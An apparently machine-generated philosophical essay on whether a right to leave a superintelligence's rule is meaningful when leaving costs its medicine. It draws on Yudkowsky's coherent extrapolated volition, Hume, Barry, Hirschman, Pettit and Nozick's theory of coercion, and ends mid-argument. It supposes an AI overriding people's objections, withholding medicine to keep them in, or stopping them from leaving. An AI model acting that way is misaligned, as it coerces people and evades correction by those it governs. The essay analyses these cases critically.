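# Whether a right to exit is meaningful when leaving means forgoing superintelligent technology

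## The choice between staying and leaving

A right to exit is a right to leave an arrangement, and stop being subject to its rule, without interference. Emigrants use one when they leave a country, and so do believers who quit a church. Philosophers have long disagreed about what such a right is worth when leaving means losing nearly everything. In their best-known case, from *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume imagined a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and wakes at sea under the master's command. He is free to leave, but only by jumping into the ocean, where he will drown. Hume used the case against the claim that people consent to a government simply by living under it. He compared the passenger to a poor peasant or artisan who is in theory free to go abroad, but who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages.

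A superintelligence could put people in a position like that of Hume's passenger. Suppose that such an AI, far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, governs the world by what people would want if they were wiser, and that anyone who objects may leave. Those who leave lose the AI's medicine, wealth and protection, while those who stay keep these things and remain under its rule. Most people alive when the AI took charge would have had no more say in the matter than the passenger had in boarding. But the passenger would drown within minutes of leaving the ship, whereas someone who leaves a superintelligence's rule might live about as long as people live today. The passenger also had a life ashore before others carried him aboard. A leaver might get her old life back, or only a worse version of it, and how meaningful her right to exit is depends a good deal on which of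 these she would get.

### An AI that governs by idealized values

Nobody has built such an AI, but Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gave a detailed early account of the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which sets out what he thought a superintelligence should do if its makers could give it any goal they liked. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and a friend who knew the facts and handed him box A would not be helping. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer account of the same proposal, gives a similar example in which someone asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and a considerate friend brings the lemonade.

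The proposal extends that ordinary courtesy much further. The AI would model human minds and work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. It would rely on these idealized values rather than what people now say they want, and act only where humankind's idealized wishes agree, which is why the name includes "coherent." In Arbital's example, nearly everybody would still object, on reflection, to an AI that turned them into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that. It would not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would still disagree about them. Agreement would depend on how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them. In the rules Yudkowsky sketched, a strong and settled preference in 10% of humanity could counter a weak and muddled one in 60%, and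 the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen.

He also hoped that the AI would rule lightly. It would rely on a small set of background rules, simple enough for everyone to learn, that worked more like laws of nature than legislation, and it would not manage the details of anyone's life. He meant the arrangement as a first step, mainly for finding out what people would want in its place. Someone may therefore object to such an AI without thinking it a tyrant, simply because she did not choose it and does not agree with it.

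The complaint may still be a good one. Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's idealized wish to her present self. At short distance, she agrees as soon as she hears the explanation. At medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance the wish makes no sense to her. Between human beings, he thinks, only short distances are safe. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true will over his protest. Yudkowsky lets a superintelligence act at longer distances because he thinks it calls for different precautions.

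An AI could correctly predict what a woman would want after fifty years of reflection and act on that prediction even though she objects today. Yudkowsky thinks it is silly to argue with one's own idealized wishes, but he does not tell anyone to defer to humankind's. He writes that the AI's conclusions would have "no moral authority" and that he would feel no duty to change his opinions to match them. The woman would still have to live with the results. A right to exit is the natural remedy because it depends on what she says she wants now.

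Yudkowsky called his essay on coherent extrapolated volition obsolete in the text itself, and Arbital's account advises against using the idea as the goal of anyone's first advanced AI. Interest has continued anyway. The *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* index page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, lists essays from as late as April 2026.

### Escape in Yudkowsky's proposal

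Yudkowsky's plan for AI morality includes an exit for humanity as a whole, but not for individuals. He complained that other plans had no emergency exit in case the programmers chose badly. In his own plan, he wrote, the "escape hatch" needs no special clause because it follows from how the system works. If humanity's idealized wish is that no AI should act on idealized wishes, the system replaces itself with something people would prefer, or shuts down. The trigger is a prediction of what wiser people would want, whatever actual people say at the time. A woman who wants out can't trigger the exit herself if the rest of the extrapolated world wants to stay in.

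Yudkowsky would start with an AI that follows a collective volition, and let people move to one that follows each person's own volition if, on reflection, that is what they want. He argues that people could not reverse this move, because nobody inside an individual arrangement has the authority to revise the rules by which individuals deal with one another. He calls this a "one-way hatch". Any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever, including mistakes about who counts as an individual. His example is infants, whose own volitions at six months may contain no wish to grow into human adults.

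A reader, whose questions Yudkowsky prints at the end of the essay, was still troubled that the AI could coerce particular people and that a minority would lack power even over themselves. Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting point that allows coercion. He is unsure whether it is correct, so he prefers a starting point from which humanity can still reach either answer. He guesses that the successor system will contain a bill of rights, but he declines to write one because he would expect to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

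The argument from order is strong against building the whole system out of separate wills. It is weaker against a single right to leave, because the stayers could still revise their own arrangement as often as they liked. It keeps some force if leaving is permanent, since the leavers' children would also grow up outside, and no later, wiser decision by the stayers could bring them back. Yudkowsky's AI might come to grant a personal right to exit, but its design does not guarantee one.

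In the essay, Yudkowsky wants the AI to catch practices that seem harmless now but that later generations will regard as crimes, as people now regard slavery. His half-playful list of candidates includes sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages, buying mass-manufactured tools, and "living without access to sandestins". Sandestins are genie-like beings in Jack Vance's fantasy stories, where wizards bind them and draw much of their power from them. Here they stand in for superintelligent servants. If wiser people did come to see life without such help as an atrocity, they might refuse to let anyone leave, above all anyone with children, or they might let people leave but insist on sending the help along. The example is partly a joke and shouldn't be taken too seriously, but it is hard to square with the idea that leavers would go with nothing.

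### What a leaver gives up

Someone who leaves loses medicine, material abundance, and protection from dangers that other people's technology creates. They can go without the medicine and abundance and be no worse off than if nobody had built the AI, but going without the protection may leave them worse off, because they could still face those dangers.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that a superintelligence that shared human aims could find cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old bodies to youthful health. If such medicine held everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, life expectancy would be 1 divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years. The 1,400-year figure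 assumes that rejuvenation would work this well, and real therapies may achieve less, but he regards the figure as conservative because it leaves out further progress against accidents and infections.

Abundance is harder to quantify. The online post *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes reserving a galaxy for people who want to live without advanced AI, and estimates that there are about ten reachable galaxies for every person alive. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI's runaway self-improvement.) A leaver with a house, a job and a garden has what many people now consider a good life, and is poor mainly in comparison with those who stay.

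Protection is different because the need for it grows with the benefits. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, argues that any deep enough understanding of the world serves both good and bad ends. Designers of gene therapies, for instance, need viruses that can infect human cells and evade the immune system, and so would someone who wanted to start a pandemic. A superintelligence that sped up science would also speed up the discovery of dangers, while defences often have to wait for whole societies to coordinate. Nielsen compares the problem to fire. Societies make buildings safe, rather than matches, through materials, fire codes and alarms, and as of 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on this.

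Someone who leaves gives up the AI's protection but still faces danger from other people, because she cannot make stayers or other leavers forget what they know how to build. Nielsen offers his argument as a heuristic, and a superintelligence that governed well might stop dangers at their source, which would protect leavers too. The size of the loss of protection is therefore unknown, but it is the only loss that could leave a person worse off than if the AI had never existed.

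### Ana's case

Ana, a hypothetical 60-year-old, serves as an example. The figures for her are made up to keep the arithmetic simple and are not predictions.

| Ana's situation | Healthy years ahead of her |
|---|---|
| She stays under the AI's rule | 200 |
| She has the AI's medicine without its rule | 150 |
| Nobody ever built the AI | 25 |
| She leaves with nothing | 18 |

Ana would choose the 150 years over the 200. She doesn't object to the medicine, and she would give up 50 years of life to be free of the rule. But the proposal doesn't offer her the 150 years, only 200 if she stays or 18 if she leaves.

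Leaving therefore costs her 182 years, and the sum has two parts:

200 − 18 = (25 − 18) + (200 − 25) = 7 + 175

By leaving, Ana loses the 7 years she would have lived if nobody had built the AI. This loss represents the dangers that other people's technology creates and the decline of ordinary hospitals and trades once most of the people who ran them have chosen to stay. She also forgoes a gain of 175 years, which nobody could have given her in a world without the AI.

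As the AI gets better, the forgone gain grows but the loss does not. If Ana could live Bostrom's 1,400 years instead of 200, her forgone gain would rise to 1,375 years, while her loss would stay at 7. Leaving would look much worse, even though she would live exactly as long after leaving as before. For Hume's passenger, the loss is much larger than the forgone gain, because he had a life on land and nearly everything he would lose by jumping is something he had before he fell asleep.

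Healthy years measure the benefits of medicine and protection fairly well but barely reflect abundance, so the figures somewhat understate what Ana would give up. The example also assumes that leaving is permanent. If she could come back after one bad winter, she could try leaving at little risk, and most of the difficulty would disappear.

Ana would have 18 years to live if she left and 200 if she stayed. Is her right to leave worth anything? Is the choice between living under the AI's rule and losing its technology a threat or an offer? If she stays because she would live so much longer, has she chosen freely, and has she consented to be governed? Could she have the medicine without being ruled by the AI? If she leaves, does anyone owe her support?

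## What makes a right to leave real

Ana has a formal exit if nobody would stop her from leaving, and an effective one if she could leave and live tolerably. People often have the first without the second. The Peace of Augsburg, a 1555 settlement between Catholics and Lutherans in the German lands, let each prince choose his subjects' religion and gave those who disagreed a right to emigrate. But they first had to pay their debts to the prince, which could be impossible. The political philosopher Brian Barry recalls the case in an extract reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike 2003). He complains that modern defenders of exit also tend not to insist that people be able to use it.

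Hume's passenger has only a formal exit, while Ana, who would have 18 healthy years outside, has an effective one by the standards of most people alive today. Philosophers have mostly discussed exit from minority religions and cultures, where the worry has been that people who leave have prospects that are too poor. Ana's prospects outside are decent, and leaving is hard for her mainly because life inside is so much longer.

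### Whether being free to go is enough

Chandran Kukathas gives the simplest answer in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures a free society as a sea of islands, each a community that may run itself as illiberally as it likes as long as it lets people leave. Most liberals think freedom of exit is necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking it sufficient, as Norton (2003) notes in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of the book. In passages that Fagan (2006) quotes in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, Kukathas calls exit the individual's only fundamental right and derives it from the claim that no authority has any right to make people join a community or remain in it. On his view, what a woman would lose by leaving may determine whether she leaves, but it doesn't affect whether she is free to leave.

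There is a good argument that having a lot to lose by leaving does not in itself make the right to leave unreal. If an employer triples a clerk's salary, she would lose far more by quitting, but nobody would say that he has taken away her freedom to quit. If it did, any community could take away its members' freedom to leave just by treating them well. Ana's forgone 175 years look a lot like the clerk's raise.

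Susan Moller Okin replied to views of this kind in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). Girls in strictly patriarchal groups often get less schooling than their brothers, marry young, and grow up believing that a good woman obeys. A woman raised this way may be legally free to leave but have no money or qualifications and be unable to picture herself living any other way. Okin therefore asks for a realistic right of exit, which includes the education, means and self-conception a person needs to use it. In a passage that Ben-Porath quotes in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (2010), Okin says that a liberal can defend group rights only if the individual's right to leave overrides them all.

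Fagan illustrates the problem with Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindu wives in the Netherlands. They can divorce under the same law as anyone else, but according to Saharso their religion forbids divorce and remarriage, their parents would face disgrace for taking them back, and they have learned that a woman becomes a mature adult through marriage. Fagan accepts that a right to exit is meant to help people whose culture forbids what they want to do or threatens to banish them for doing it. But it can hardly help someone who could not leave without losing her sense of who she is. Ana, who remembers life before the AI, might escape that constraint, but someone born under the AI's rule who had never been ill or worked for a living might not.

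Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, observes that leaving is often impossible or unwanted for these women because they would have to leave their whole world behind. Many would rather stay and not be mistreated, much as Ana would rather have the medicine and not be ruled.

Kukathas first replies that freedom depends on whether people can act on their preferences, wherever those preferences came from. He describes a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his village but has friends, skill and faith, and may even have an interest in not questioning them. His second reply, which I think is better, concerns the people who would have to supply what Okin asks for.

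To give every girl those capacities, a state must intervene in schooling, marriage and inheritance, and states have a long record of doing this badly.

Ben-Porath takes both worries seriously. She thinks a bare right to exit is little more than lip service, citing the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous Mormon sect. Some of these young men left and the sect's leader sent others away, and many ended up unemployed or abusing drugs. But she also describes how, after allegations of rape and forced marriage, officials removed 439 children and young women from the sect's ranch in Texas, some of the women against their stated wishes. She proposes that the state interfere less inside such groups and do more outside them, through "entrance paths" that help leavers find work and a place in civic life. Rothschild (2025), in *The Right to Exit Religion*,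 likewise counts the ability to enter a new community as part of the right. Norton, who is sympathetic to Kukathas, still requires that everyone get an education and have some other way to make a living.

Kukathas is right that losing a lot by leaving doesn't by itself make a person unfree, but it matters what they lose. The clerk who quits goes back to roughly the wage she had before her raise, while the Hindu wife loses her family and standing, which she had before she married. Most of Ana's loss is like the clerk's, but a small part of it, the 7 years, is like the wife's.

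In *Rights of Exit* (1998), the legal philosopher Leslie Green starts from the fact that churches, universities and families restrict their members in ways that would plainly be unjust if a state did the same, and that members who complain may be told to love it or leave it. Few people would accept that answer from a state that banned a newspaper, because leaving one's country means giving up too much. So if the right to leave is to excuse a church's restrictions, leaving a church must be far easier than leaving a country. Where it isn't, members also need rights that protect them while they stay.

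Kukathas answered an earlier version of this argument by pointing out that people can freely take large risks. Green agrees, but thinks the question is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state that the group's members can do without other rights. Kukathas could still reply that a state would have to enforce those rights, and that a state is harder to leave than any church.

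That answer does not apply to an AI that governs the world, since its rule resembles a state's from the start. Kukathas also wrote in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) that a substantial freedom to leave depends on a wider society that is open to leavers. A young man who leaves a sect moves from a small community into a much larger and richer one, which can easily afford to train and house him. Ana would move from a large, rich society into a smaller and poorer one, where people could welcome her but would have little to give her in place of what she had left.

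### Barry's three kinds of cost

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Barry sorts the costs of leaving a group by what a liberal state should do about them:

- **Intrinsic costs** are part of leaving itself, and no state could remove them. A Catholic whom the Church excommunicates loses the sacraments.
- **Associative costs** arise when other people use their own freedom to avoid the leaver, as when old friends stop calling. A state could try to forbid this but should not, because people may choose their company.
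- **External costs** are those that nobody has a right to impose. If an employer sacks a worker for leaving the employer's church, the state should prevent it or see that the worker gets compensation.

Barry's general rule, in the extract that Matravers and Pike reprint, is that a group may expel people who break its norms but may not subject them to "gratuitous losses". Courts do not always give former members this much protection. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), which Green cites, the Supreme Court of Canada refused expelled members of a Hutterite colony any share of the colony's property.

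The loss of the AI's medicine could be intrinsic, associative or external. It is intrinsic if rejuvenation works only when the AI watches Ana's body constantly and can overrule her when she endangers it, because then nobody could give her the medicine without the AI's rule. It is associative if she goes untreated because human doctors who stayed prefer not to see leavers. It is external if the AI could send her a yearly injection at almost no cost but withholds it so that she will stay, which would be a very clear case of gratuitous loss.

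This is a technical question, and the AI may be the only one able to tell which of these is true. Anyone can see that a job in a shop has nothing to do with the sacraments, but Ana can't tell whether a treatment that no human understands requires the AI's rule.

Barry's classification of costs also gives an awkward result for the 7 years. Part of that loss occurs because doctors and tradesmen exercise their right to stay. That makes it an associative cost, which Barry thinks the state should leave alone. Yet this part of the loss helps make Ana worse off than if nobody had built the AI, whereas the forgone 175 years do not. If the state compensated leavers only for external costs, it might give her back much of the 175 years but none of this part of the 7.

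Barry could also rely on a state with the authority to order the church and the employer to pay. Nobody would have such authority over a superintelligence that governs the world, so it would have to rule on complaints against itself.

### Escape, agreement and discipline

How much people can lose by leaving and still have a right to exit worth having depends on what they want the right for. It can let them escape mistreatment, show that those who stay agree to the arrangement, and restrain a ruler who is afraid of losing them. The philosopher Daniel Sharp (2023) argues in *The Right to Emigrate* that no single reason explains the right to leave a country. If the right existed only to rescue people whose basic rights are in danger, Norwegians would not have it, yet most people think Norway would be wrong to stop them from leaving.

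Escape can be worth having even when it means giving up a great deal. Refugees flee with nothing and are glad they could. But the more people lose by leaving, the worse things must get before leaving is worthwhile. Suppose Ana cares only about how many healthy years she has and how good they are, and each of her 200 healthy years under the AI's rule is worth some fraction *q* of a year outside it. She is better off leaving only if 200 × *q* is less than the number of healthy years she would have outside.

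| What Ana takes with her | Healthy years outside | She gains by leaving if a year under the AI is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 9% of a year outside |
| Enough to make good the 7 years | 25 | 12.5% of a year outside |
| The AI's medicine | 150 | 75% of a year outside |

If she must leave with nothing, the AI could make each year of her life more than ten times worse before she would gain by leaving. If it could offer her Bostrom's 1,400 years instead of 200, the threshold for leaving would fall from 9% to about 1.3%, and the option to leave would protect her from less. Real people do not value their lives by multiplying length by quality, and someone who cared more about her independence than about a long life would leave much sooner. Still, a right to leave that requires giving up so much protects people from atrocities but does little about petty tyranny.

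Staying shows agreement only if people can leave without giving up much. Imagine 1,000 people under the AI's rule, of whom 600 approve of it and 400 object. If leaving required no sacrifice and all the objectors left, everyone who remained would approve. If it required so great a sacrifice that only four objectors left, 396 of the remaining 996 people, or about 40%, would still object, and an observer who took staying for approval would be wrong about them. Ana would be one of the 396 if she would give up 50 years of life to be free of the AI's rule, but not 182.

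Sharp makes the same complaint about countries. He argues that remaining in one isn't valid consent unless people have a real alternative, and that emigration is usually too burdensome to be one. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) recounts how Michael Otsuka tried to remove this difficulty by imagining an enormous archipelago of societies that people could choose from.

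Exit can discipline an organisation even if not everyone is able to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how people respond when a firm or other organisation gets worse, either by going elsewhere (exit) or by complaining (voice). He thought a failing firm was most likely to recover if it had a mix of alert and inert customers. The alert ones warn the firm by leaving, while the inert ones keep paying, which gives it time to improve. Leaving can therefore be difficult for most people and still discipline the firm, provided that enough others can do it.

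Exit can also strengthen or weaken the complaints of those who stay. The political theorist Robert Taylor, drawing on Hirschman, gives the example of a wife who is more likely to answer back to a domineering husband if she can afford a divorce. But when rich parents take their children out of a bad state school, the school loses the parents who would have complained most effectively. In *Exit Left* (2017), Taylor suggests that easier exit leaves the most vulnerable worse off at first, because the advantaged leave, but better off later, once they too can credibly threaten to leave. He concludes that exit restrains the powerful only if it is legal, affordable and "costly to potential abusers".

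### A ruler with nothing to lose

One of Hirschman's own cases shows that customers leaving may not make a provider improve if their departure costs it nothing. The Nigerian railways ran badly in the 1960s even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. The government covered the railways' losses, so they had little reason to win customers back, and the shippers most likely to complain had already switched to the roads.

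Human rulers usually lose something when people leave. Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, recalls Benjamin Constant's observation that money had made people freer than land could, because a dissident can take his savings across a border. Taylor similarly argues that cities will treat residents better if they lose tax revenue when residents leave. He admits that this works poorly against whole countries, because only large companies and a small elite can easily leave them.

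The threat of leaving would work even less well against a superintelligence. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about life under such AIs, argues that technologically mature superintelligent AIs would have no practical use for humanity. They would not need people's taxes, labour or military service, and the only resources that mattered to them in the long run would be matter and the time and energy to use it. If half of humanity left, the AI could still do everything it did before. Making exit easier would give Ana a better escape and make the choice to stay better evidence of agreement, but her departure would still not threaten the AI.

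A superintelligence that doesn't need people would also have less reason to mistreat them. The essay points out that farm animals and conquered peoples have suffered mostly because somebody was extracting something from them, and a superintelligence would have nothing to extract. It would have no reason to lock people in either, whereas East Germany built the Berlin Wall because it was losing workers it needed. But it may also lack a motive to look after people, and the essay assumes that the AIs care about humanity at least slightly.

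### Whether a well-meaning ruler needs discipline

A defender of the AI could reply that it needs no discipline, because its whole purpose is to do what people would want if they were wiser. A good doctor on a fixed salary is troubled when patients stop coming, even though she loses no money. If people left, an AI that cared about them might likewise ask what it had got wrong.

A superintelligence would learn less from departures than a doctor learns from patients who leave. It could probably predict who would leave, so it would learn something only when its predictions were wrong. An AI that governs by the values people would hold if they were wiser could also explain any departure by concluding that a wiser version of the person would have stayed. It would learn from these departures only if its makers had required it to treat them as evidence that it was wrong about what the wiser person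 would want.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object even if the AI made no mistakes. He holds that one party dominates another when it has "the capacity to interfere with impunity and at will" in the other's choices, whether or not it uses that capacity. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind whenever he liked. On this view, a right to exit protects Ana from domination only if she can use it without ruinous loss, or if the AI would lose something by driving her away.

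Pettit says interference is not arbitrary if it follows the interests and ideas of the person who suffers it, an exception that might seem to help the AI. In his example, a man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells the friend not to return it without a day's notice. If the man asks for it back at once and the friend refuses, the friend is not dominating him. But as Taylor stresses, the friend is following the man's instructions. Yudkowsky's AI could act on wishes that Ana has never expressed and, if it extrapolates far enough, would not even recognize. Taylor adds that exit could replace instructions if the man could choose among many keepers and drop any who served him badly. Ana cannot switch in this way because she has only one superintelligence.

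The defender's better reply is that the AI could not interfere at will. If its makers had fixed its values so firmly that it could not come to mistreat anyone, its goodwill could not change as a master's can, and people who knew this would have much less to fear from its power. But they would need to be very sure of it, and Yudkowsky did not trust himself even to write a bill of rights.

Leaving would not put pressure on the AI, even if people had doubts. A superintelligence that had turned against people could stop them from leaving. The right to leave is most useful when the AI means well and keeps its promise to let people go, but is mistaken about what is good for them. Some people could then escape the mistake, but their departure would not force the AI to correct it.

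Those who stayed would need other protection. *An Organizational Coase Theorem*, a paper on how organisations govern their members, describes a trade-off in which constitutional limits on authority increase as it becomes harder to leave. This fits Green's view that people who can't easily leave need rights where they are. For Ana, such rights might include firm limits on what the AI may do to her and a way to contest its decisions, the remedy Pettit favours for states. The AI's makers would have to build in these protections from the start, since nobody could impose them on a superintelligence afterwards.

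## Whether "stay or lose the technology" is a threat or an offer

The AI tells Ana that she will keep its medicine if she stays and lose it if she leaves. If that is a threat, the AI is coercing her much as a robber would, and her staying does little to justify its rule. If it is an offer, the AI has given her an option she would not otherwise have had, and she can no more complain of coercion than someone who receives a generous job offer.

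Threats and offers are easy to confuse because both attach a good result to one choice and a worse result to the other. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), the philosopher Scott Anderson imagines a customer who badly wants his first edition of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. If Anderson sets a very high price, one could describe him as threatening to keep the book from her unless she pays. Most people would still call this an offer, because refusing leaves her no worse off than she was before he named his price. They are using her earlier position as a baseline, and much of the disagreement about Ana is over which baseline to use.

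### Nozick's two baselines

Most recent philosophy on the subject starts from Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives his conditions in a simplified form. Applied to Ana, they mean that the AI coerces her into staying if all of the following are true:

1. The AI aims to keep Ana from leaving.
2. It tells her that if she leaves, it will do something that makes leaving less attractive to her.
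3. She believes it.
4. She stays.
5. Part of her reason for staying is to avoid what the AI would do.

Nozick also thought it mattered why the proposer would carry out the consequence. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a course handout on the essay, discusses an employer who announces that he will close his factory if the workers vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing only to frighten them, but warning them if he would prefer to close a unionised factory and wants them to know. The case is harder if he would close anyway but makes the announcement to sway the vote.

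The AI might likewise be warning Ana, if its medicine really can't work for people it doesn't govern. But if it could easily treat people who leave, and withholds the medicine to make her stay, it is threatening her, like the employer who would rather keep his factory open.

Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the proposed consequence with the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes the result of an action worse than it would normally be, and an offer makes it better. He saw that this test fails when the normal course of events is itself immoral. Suppose a slave owner beats his slave every morning, then promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs an unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beat or own the slave. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry in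 the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls what normally happens the statistical baseline and what morality requires the moral baseline.

Nozick's case of an addict supports using the normal course of events as the baseline instead. A dealer usually sells the addict a dose for $20, but today he will sell only if the addict also beats someone up. Morality presumably requires the dealer to sell no drugs, so the proposal makes the addict no worse off than he would be under the moral baseline. Yet Nozick thinks the dealer is threatening him, because the addict was counting on his usual dose. He concludes that the right baseline is whichever course of events the recipient prefers, which is the morally required one for the slave and the normal one for the addict.

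Nozick's rule gives Ana less say than it seems to, because she can choose her baseline only from what would normally happen and what morality requires. She would most like 150 years with the medicine and no conditions. If morality requires the AI to give her the medicine unconditionally, the AI is threatening her. If it doesn't, her wish has no effect on the verdict, just as a shopper's wish for free bread does not turn the baker's price into a threat. Applying Nozick's rule to Ana therefore requires first working out what the AI owes her.

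### What would have happened otherwise

Harry Frankfurt, in *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973), objected to using the normal course of events as the baseline, even in cases that involve nothing outrageous. A butcher who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they normally expect, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Zimmerman agrees in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), at least where the customers can get a better price elsewhere. According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), another handout from the same course, Frankfurt would ask whether the recipient would have been better off without the proposer's intervention.

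The choice between these tests could matter a great deal to leavers. Suppose the AI sent free injections to everyone outside its rule for thirty years, then announced that it would stop unless they came back. This would be a threat compared with what leavers had come to expect. On Frankfurt's test it would be only a worse offer, since they would never have had the injections without the AI. But if they had closed their hospitals because they no longer needed them, losing the injections would leave them worse off than if the AI had never sent any, and Frankfurt's test would also count the announcement as a threat.

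It is also unclear how much to subtract. Nozick noticed this difficulty with punishment. If a judge threatens to punish a burglar for his next burglary, we could subtract that one punishment or all punishment of anyone, and nobody knows what the world would be like without any punishment. Zimmerman finds a similar problem with wages. In a perfectly competitive market, taking away one employer's offer makes no difference to a worker, because every other employer pays the same. Taking away wage labour altogether might leave him much better off, if a decent form of socialism is possible.

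If the AI had made its proposal to everybody except Ana, other people would still have accepted it, the hospitals would still have lost their staff, and she would have 18 years. If the AI had made its proposal to nobody, the doctors would still be at work and she would have about 25. Zimmerman sees no reason to avoid imagining the proposal away for everybody when people can tell what would have happened without it. Ana can roughly tell, because she remembers life before the AI. Her great-grandchildren could not, because nobody would know how far human medicine might have come in another hundred years without the AI.

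### When the proposer owes the benefit

Alan Wertheimer developed the moral baseline most fully in his book *Coercion* (1987). *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on the book, gives the example of a man who comes across a drowning swimmer and proposes to rescue him for $10,000. The swimmer would otherwise drown, so by the statistical test this is an offer, and a very good one. But if morality requires the man to rescue him for free, the proposal is a threat, because it would leave the swimmer $10,000 worse off than he should be.

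Wertheimer also describes a phenomenological test, based on how the proposal feels to the person who receives it. Ana might regard the AI's medicine as a windfall, while someone born under its rule might take it for granted and feel threatened by the prospect of losing it. Wertheimer does not think any one test is right for every purpose. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out that on his theory the moral baseline is the one that counts for the questions people usually care about, such as whether a proposal is wrong and whether the person who gave in is responsible for what she did.

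Two cases in Garnett (2018), *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, show the appeal of a moral baseline. A man urgently needs some medicine. In the first case, a private pharmacist offers to prepare it for $50, a reasonable price that he can easily afford. In the second, a public pharmacist whose job is to dispense the medicine free demands a $50 kickback for it. The man pays the same amount for the same medicine in both cases, and has equally little choice. But only in the second case did he already have a right to the medicine, so only then could he fairly demand his money back on the ground that the pharmacist coerced him.

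If the AI owes people its medicine, demanding obedience in return is a threat, like a public pharmacist demanding a kickback, but if it owes them nothing, it is making an offer, as a private pharmacist does. Nozick later argued that a medical researcher who invents a cure may sell it on his own terms. The superintelligence differs from that researcher because it also governs its patients.

### Ana's choice against each baseline

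The table compares Ana's 18 years outside and 200 years inside with each of the baselines.

| Baseline | Years | If she leaves | If she stays | What the AI is making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI makes its proposal to everyone but Ana | 18 | No change | Gains 182 | An offer |
| Nobody ever built the AI | 25 | Loses 7 | Gains 175 | A threat and an offer |
| The AI owes her the medicine unconditionally | 150 | Loses 132 | Gains 50, but under a rule she would give up 50 years to escape | A threat |

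The philosopher Hillel Steiner coined the word "throffer" for a proposal that combines a threat with an offer. Against the 25-year baseline, the AI is making Ana a throffer, since refusing would leave her 7 years worse off and accepting would leave her 175 years better off. In his encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers*, which has the same title as Zimmerman's essay, Anderson reports that theorists have thought how coercive a throffer is depends mainly on how strong the threat is, and much less on how attractive the offer is.

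We can tell whether the threat or the offer keeps Ana inside by considering each alone. Suppose she would give up at most 100 years of life to be free of the AI's rule. With only the threat, she would have 25 years if she stayed and 18 if she left, so she would leave. With only the offer, she would have 200 years if she stayed and 25 if she left, so she would stay. The offer therefore keeps her inside, and the threat makes no difference to her decision.

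The threat would only change the decisions of people who would give up 175 years to be free but not 182, and there can't be many of them. Everyone else would make the same choice whether or not the AI made up for the 7 lost years. They may still have a complaint about the loss, since people can be wronged even when it doesn't change what they do.

The result is very different if the AI owes people the medicine. Someone in Ana's position would lose only 50 years by leaving with the medicine, but 182 by leaving with nothing. Withholding the medicine therefore changes the decision of everyone who, like Ana, would give up 50 years to leave but not 182. Whether the AI threatens her in a way that affects what she does depends almost entirely on whether it owes her the medicine.

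### Whether a genuine offer can coerce

Zimmerman rejects that conclusion because he thinks some offers coerce, and that one can identify them without deciding what anybody owes. He begins with how much is at stake. A proposal coerces someone only if giving in is much better for her than refusing:

u(she complies and avoids the penalty) − u(she refuses and suffers it) ≥ *n*

Here *u* stands for how good an outcome is for her, and *n* is a threshold. A robber's demand for a traveller's money or his life is far above the threshold. A demand for his money under threat of tying his shoelaces together is far below it, because the traveller would rather have his laces tied than hand over his money. Zimmerman has no clear intuition about a man who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer, and he doubts that anyone can make *n* precise.

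If Ana would give up at most 100 years of life to be free, she values 200 years under the AI's rule as much as 100 free years. Leaving gives her 18 free years, so she would lose the equivalent of 82, which is surely enough to meet the threshold. For someone who would give up at most 181 years, staying is better by only one year, which is more like the blazer case. But the threshold can't be the whole test, because the difference would grow whenever the AI's medicine improved, even though the AI treated her no worse.

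Zimmerman therefore adds two conditions for an offer to be coercive. The recipient must strongly prefer a different starting point that is technologically and economically possible, and the person making the offer must be actively preventing her from having it. The slave owner's offer meets both conditions, since the slave would much rather be free and the owner prevents it. So the bargain over the beating is coercive even if one calls it an offer.

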